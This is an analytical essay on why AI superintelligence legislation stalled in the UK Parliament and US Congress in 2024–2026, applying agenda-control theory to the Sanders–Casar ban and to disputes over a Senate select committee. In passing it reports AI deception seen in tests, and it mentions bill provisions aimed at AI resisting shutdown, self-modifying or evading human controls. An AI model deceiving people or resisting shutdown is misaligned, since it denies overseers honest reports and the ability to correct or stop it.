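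An earlier bill to regulate AI had made more progress in the Lords. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, introduced it to create a new AI regulator. Peers debated it in March 2024, as Hansard's *Second Reading* (2024) records, and later passed it. He reintroduced it in March 2025, but UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2025) lists only a first reading, a formality without debate. In a short debate in June 2026, he was still asking ministers for their view of the case for such a law, according to Parallel Parliament. His bill would have regulated AI without banning its development, so resistance to AI legislation was not limited to bans.

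Opposition parties could have forced a Commons vote on superintelligence on one of their opposition days. Conservatives, Liberal Democrats and Scottish Nationalists had signed the September letter, but no opposition party appears to have used a day for this purpose. The outcome is therefore explained partly by party leaders' weak interest in a vote and otherwise by the government's control of parliamentary time. Ministers made a decision when they publicly refused to support the bill, but the result in Parliament was closer to a nondecision because the rules let MPs avoid taking a position.

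Any peer can also get a vote by proposing a relevant amendment to a government bill and insisting on a division. In 2025, peers used this method to defeat the government repeatedly over whether AI companies should disclose the copyrighted works they train on, and the Commons had to vote on the subject each time. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill might give peers a similar chance on superintelligence, if they can word an amendment narrowly enough to count as a cyber security measure.

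## Control of the agenda in the US Congress in 2026

The majority party's leaders control most of the timetable in Congress, much as the government does in Westminster. Republicans led both chambers in 2026, and there is no sign that they scheduled a vote on the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled that September. The leaders may have blocked a bill that could have passed, or they may have seen no point in taking up one that was bound to fail.

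### How a gatekeeper decides what to block

Cox and McCubbins argue in *Setting the Agenda*, a study of the US House of Representatives, that a majority party's main power is to choose what reaches a vote. Other scholars had doubted that parties matter much in Congress, arguing that the pressures on members cancel out and bills end up near the centre of opinion in the chamber. Cox and McCubbins reply that a party that chooses the bills can shape the law even if members at the centre decide every vote.

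In a simple example, policies lie on a line from 0 to 100. The floor's median member, who has equal numbers of colleagues on either side, is at 50, and a gatekeeper from the majority party is at 70. Members can amend any bill the gatekeeper releases, and they will amend it to 50 because a majority prefers 50 to any other point. The gatekeeper therefore has to decide whether to release a bill by comparing existing policy with 50, whatever the bill originally proposed.

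The gatekeeper, at 70, is 20 points from 50. Releasing a bill therefore makes the gatekeeper worse off whenever existing policy, q, is less than 20 points from 70, which means between 50 and 90.

| Existing policy | Distance from the gatekeeper | What the gatekeeper does |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | Releases the bill, and policy moves to 50 |
| 60 | 10 | Blocks it |
| 85 | 15 | Blocks it |
| 95 | 25 | Releases the bill, and policy moves to 50 |

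A majority of the floor would vote for change in all four cases. When existing policy is at 85, that majority wants to move it by 35 points but never gets to vote on it. At 95, existing policy is so extreme that even the gatekeeper prefers the policy the floor would pass.

The result assumes that members judge policies only by how far they are from their own position on a single line, that the gatekeeper knows where everyone stands and loses nothing by blocking a bill, and that members are free to amend. House leaders often forbid amendments, so members can only choose between the leaders' bill and existing policy. With existing policy at 85, the median member would then accept anything down to 15, so a gatekeeper at 70 could get a bill passed at exactly 70.

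*Buying Negative Agenda Control in the U.S. House* (Jenkins and Monroe, 2012) finds that the majority-party members who lose from blocking are those in the 30 percent of the blocked range closest to the floor median. On this line, they would be between 50 and 62. A member at 55 would prefer 50 to most of the policies the leaders are protecting, so the leaders have to keep that member loyal in other ways, such as with campaign money.

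### Ways around a gatekeeper

A discharge petition can force a bill out of a House committee that has held it for 30 legislative days. It needs signatures from 218 members, a majority of the full House. In November 2025 a petition forced a vote on releasing the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, after Republican leaders had resisted for months. The House passed the bill 427 to 1. In both this vote and the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws, almost nobody was willing to publicly defend a position that had prevailed while there was no vote.

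Such successes are rare. Cox and McCubbins compare faith in the discharge petition to the Coase theorem, an economic result that assumes nothing hinders bargaining. A member of the majority who signs publicly defies the leaders, and may need their help with something else the following week. Blocking a bill can also hurt the majority party. Cox and McCubbins (2012), in *The Costs of Agenda Control*, note that the party may face intense public pressure over a bill, particularly if a president from the other party is pushing it.

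In the Senate, members can try to attach a proposal to another bill, often the annual defence bill. But the majority leader has ways to prevent amendments, and most bills need 60 votes to end debate. Forty-one senators can therefore prevent a final vote on a bill even when the majority leader wants it to pass. The president can also veto a bill, and Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override the veto.

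A discharge petition was hardly an option for the superintelligence ban in 2026, because the House rarely meets for 30 days between late September and the end of an election year. All unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, so Sanders and Casar will have to introduce their bill again.

### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. One covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government.

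The word "match" makes the first definition wider than the usual one, so the bill would probably also ban artificial general intelligence. ControlAI's British draft relied only on the danger to national security.

The main provisions were:

- **A permanent ban.** Nobody could develop or deploy superintelligence.
- **A pause.** Companies would have to stop developing advanced AI until a new federal department was running and had set safety rules.
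- **A Department of Artificial Intelligence.** Its officials, advised by a board of experts, would monitor frontier systems and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown. They would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.
- **Penalties.** A person could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face the "corporate death penalty," which generally means that the government dissolves it.
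- **International agreements.** The United States would seek a worldwide ban through diplomacy and measures such as export controls.

The bill would require companies to submit plans to the department before developing advanced systems and to get its approval before releasing them, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). It would also cover systems with "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive people, to modify their own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

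These traits are the bill's weakest point. Researchers have already seen models deceive people in tests, so the bill's reach depends largely on how capable a model must be before a trait counts. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalize today's AI. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs.

Despite its drafting problems, this bill would have put the question of whether to pursue transformative AI directly to Congress. If enacted, it would have required companies to stop at a stated level of capability, however safe they thought their next system was. Neither the defence act's AI committee nor the Senate's roadmap would have required that.

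### Support and objections

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Associated Press, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, 2026). A software engineer at Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

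Some people who shared the sponsors' fears did not support the ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach." He had already asked President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to negotiate an enforceable agreement. Casar said others, including people in the industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without such an agreement.

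Trump's objection was more basic. The day before Sanders and Casar presented their bill, he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead of China. On that view, the bill would forbid Americans to win. The sponsors responded by proposing to make an international ban official policy, but the pause at home would have started without one.

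The Associated Press thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on even milder rules. That is a journalist's judgment, not a vote count, but the lukewarm response from a sympathetic group supports it.

### Milder bills waited too

By mid-September, members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI development, but McDaniel (2026) warned in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that doing so might take some time.

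Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill. The bill, which they had introduced a year earlier, would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and would fine them at least $1 million a day for releasing a system without complying. It would regulate frontier AI without banning any level of capability. There is no sign that the leaders had allowed a vote by early December.

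This is better evidence of gatekeeping than anything that happened to the ban. The sponsors came from both parties, had a text, and asked for a vote by name. But two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan safety bill before the election. If the negotiators could not agree on a bill, the majority leader was not the only obstacle.

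House committees advanced bills on narrower subjects. House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* records that the committee sent the full House a bill on guidelines for federal data and another called the AI Security and Innovation Act. Members adopted amendments from both parties to the second bill by voice vote. Committee approval does not guarantee a floor vote, however, because House leaders decide which approved bills to bring up.

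### Why it matters which committee gets a bill

Each committee has its own subjects, agencies and regular witnesses, which affect what its members ask. The Senate Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz chaired in 2026, covers interstate commerce and science policy. It oversees the Federal Trade Commission and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2025). Members of such a committee will naturally ask how AI affects business and which technical standards it should meet.

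One example is a Senate Commerce subcommittee's hearing in March 2026. Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* described a panel of mostly industry witnesses. The day before, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, had asked for formal safety standards in written comments. By then a bipartisan bill to create a network of AI laboratories was on its way to the Senate floor. One hearing proves little, and the chair's preferences may explain its tone just as well as the committee's jurisdiction does.

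The ban bill falls under several committees. The judiciary committees cover its prison terms, the committees on government organization cover its new department, the foreign affairs committees cover its international agreements, and the commerce committees cover the AI industry itself. In the House, the Speaker can send such a bill to several committees, and each can delay it. The Senate normally sends a bill to the committee with the strongest claim to it, which would then judge the whole bill from its own point of view.

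Jurisdiction only partly determines what a committee discusses. Blumenthal's subcommittee on privacy and technology discussed human extinction in 2023 because he and his witnesses wanted to. But a chair who prefers to avoid the subject can say, with some justification, that it belongs to another committee.

### The dispute over a Senate select committee

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Chuck Schumer for the post of Senate majority leader. AI became an issue in the contest. On 20 November, the Associated Press article *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were debating how to put guardrails on AI quickly in the next Congress.

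In a letter to both candidates dated 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado complained that the Senate was acting too slowly (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He asked them to consider a select committee with enough power and resources to keep up with AI. He also wanted Congress to consider banning recursive self-improvement by AI systems.

Hickenlooper did not oppose AI development. Days earlier, *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026) had summarized his position as racing China while regulating frontier models the way nuclear weapons and airplanes are regulated. He was not the first to suggest a special committee.

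| Senator | Proposed body | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ruben Gallego | Bipartisan Senate select committee with subpoena power | Hold hearings and recommend laws |
| Ben Ray Luján | Bipartisan Senate select committee | Help Congress keep pace with AI |
| John Hickenlooper | Senate select committee | Complement existing committees and keep attention on AI |
| Chris Van Hollen | Bipartisan joint committee | Develop bipartisan legislation with advice from a range of experts |
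| Chuck Schumer | No new body in his office's public reply | Prepare a broad AI bill with incoming committee chairs |

Luján argued that Congress needed a dedicated institution for AI (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Van Hollen said the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). He would let existing committees continue their oversight and revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress independent technical advice until 1995.

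Schumer's spokesperson said he had been working with the incoming Democratic chairs for months. That approach has an advantage because the chairs already have staff and the authority to send bills to the floor. A new committee takes time to set up, and it threatens the influence of the chairs whose cooperation it needs. A joint committee would also need the House's agreement.

In 2007 the Democratic leaders of the House set up a select committee on global warming. John Dingell, who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee and came from Michigan, the home of the car industry, said such committees were "as useful and relevant as feathers on a fish." The new committee could hold hearings but could not send bills to the floor, so Dingell could still block climate bills. The larger change came in late 2008, when Democrats replaced him as chair with Henry Waxman, who supported climate laws more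 strongly. The House passed a climate bill in June 2009 by 219 to 212, but the Senate never voted on it.

A more powerful committee could create the opposite problem. The joint committee that helped to sustain the old policy monopoly on nuclear power had authority over nearly all nuclear legislation. A joint committee on AI might likewise come to depend on the companies it oversees, and those companies would then need to influence only one committee to stop a bill.

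In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) called Schumer's closed forums of 2023 a consequential mistake. They had objected to them in a letter to Schumer at the time. Open hearings would at least leave a more complete record of who asked for what than the partial one the forums left.

The special committee that Senator Ruben Gallego proposed would have started from the premise that the country should pursue transformative AI, unless its members chose to reopen that question. He made the proposal after Anthropic researchers warned that AI could destroy humanity. But he wanted the committee to study how the country could adopt safeguards and remain the leader in AI development, according to his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*.

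### Whether gatekeeping or a lack of votes explains the ban's position

The 0-to-100 line can show how the two explanations fit together. On this line, 0 means stopping all advanced AI and 100 means no federal limits. Suppose existing policy is at 85, because Congress requires little of frontier developers, and the ban is at 10. Suppose also that the median member, who wants compulsory safeguards, is at 50 and Republican leaders are at 70. These positions are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

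On these numbers, the ban would fail, because the median member is 40 points from the ban and 35 from existing policy. But if members could amend the bill, they would turn it into compulsory safeguards at 50, which would pass. The leaders prefer existing policy, at 85, to those safeguards, so they have a reason to keep the ban bill off the floor even though a majority opposes the ban itself.

The ban was therefore unlikely to pass because too few members supported it, but that does not explain why it never came to a vote. Leaders sometimes schedule a proposal because they expect it to lose. In March 2019 Mitch McConnell, then the Republican majority leader, forced a vote on the Green New Deal, a climate plan that many Democrats had endorsed. It got no votes in favour and 57 against, with 42 Democrats and Sanders, an independent, voting "present" to avoid taking a side. The vote was on whether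 to begin debate, so nobody could amend the plan to make it more popular.

Republican leaders could have tried the same with superintelligence. They may have held back because the issue divided their own side as well, since Hawley wanted strict rules and Steve Bannon had called for a ban. This would fit Cox and McCubbins's view that a majority party survives largely by avoiding votes that split it. A simpler reason is that the bill was only weeks old and an election was near. Both reasons are plausible even if no one in the industry asked for a delay.

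Lack of support and lack of time explain the ban's position in 2026 better than gatekeeping does. Gatekeeping is a more plausible explanation for the lack of votes on milder rules, but the failed negotiations weaken that explanation too. Stronger evidence of gatekeeping would be a leader's private count showing a majority for compulsory tests, or testimony that leaders kept a bill back because they feared how members would amend it.

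Under this model, the incidents of the summer might have changed leaders' behaviour without changing their principles. If AI becomes more dangerous while the law stays the same, existing policy moves to the right on this line. At 95 it would be 25 points from the leaders' position, and they would rather release a bill and accept 50, which is 20 points away, than keep existing policy. This may partly explain why more lawmakers were willing to regulate AI in September, though polls may also have influenced many of them.

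### What may change in January 2027

Democrats will gain control of committees, the floor schedule and subpoenas in both chambers on 3 January. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects Democrats' promises to investigate. As of late November, the most recent was Hakeem Jeffries's pledge to investigate Nvidia and the Commerce Department, which has little to do with superintelligence. But committees could also use subpoenas to find out what AI companies told legislators in private about the bills of 2026. Researchers who study nondecisions seldom get such evidence.

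Suppose the new gatekeepers are at 40 on the same line. They are 10 points from the median, so they would block a bill only if existing policy lay between 30 and 50. With existing policy at 85, they would release a bill, and members would amend it to 50. The model therefore predicts that members would vote on compulsory safeguards, but that a ban on superintelligence would still be too far from the median to pass.

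In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that the Democrats were also divided, between members who wanted to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping rules. Cox and McCubbins argue that the less a party's members agree, the more they want the power to block each other's proposals. So a Democratic majority could keep the ban off the floor for the same reason Republicans might have.

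Leading Democrats showed more interest in a narrower ban. Hickenlooper wanted to consider prohibiting recursive self-improvement, and Van Hollen wanted to prohibit it where it could let AI agents evade human controls such as shutdown switches. Casar called such a ban a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason. The ban would be close to a decision on whether to pursue transformative AI, since many researchers expect self-improving AI to be the fastest way to reach it. Van Hollen's version might still allow recursive self-improvement by any company that could persuade a regulator that its controls would work.

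A vote in Congress need not produce a law. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed to end debate and 11 short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Trump opposes slowing AI development and could veto a ban, but a veto would at least put his position on the record along with the members' votes.

Sanders supported Van Hollen for majority leader. By late November, 16 senators had publicly backed Schumer and six had backed Van Hollen, while about 31 were undecided or had not made their choice clear, according to a count that Giella cited. The winner will be able to schedule a vote on the ban once Sanders reintroduces it. If Sanders asks for a vote and a Democratic leader also refuses, Republican control of the agenda will no longer be enough to explain the lack of one.
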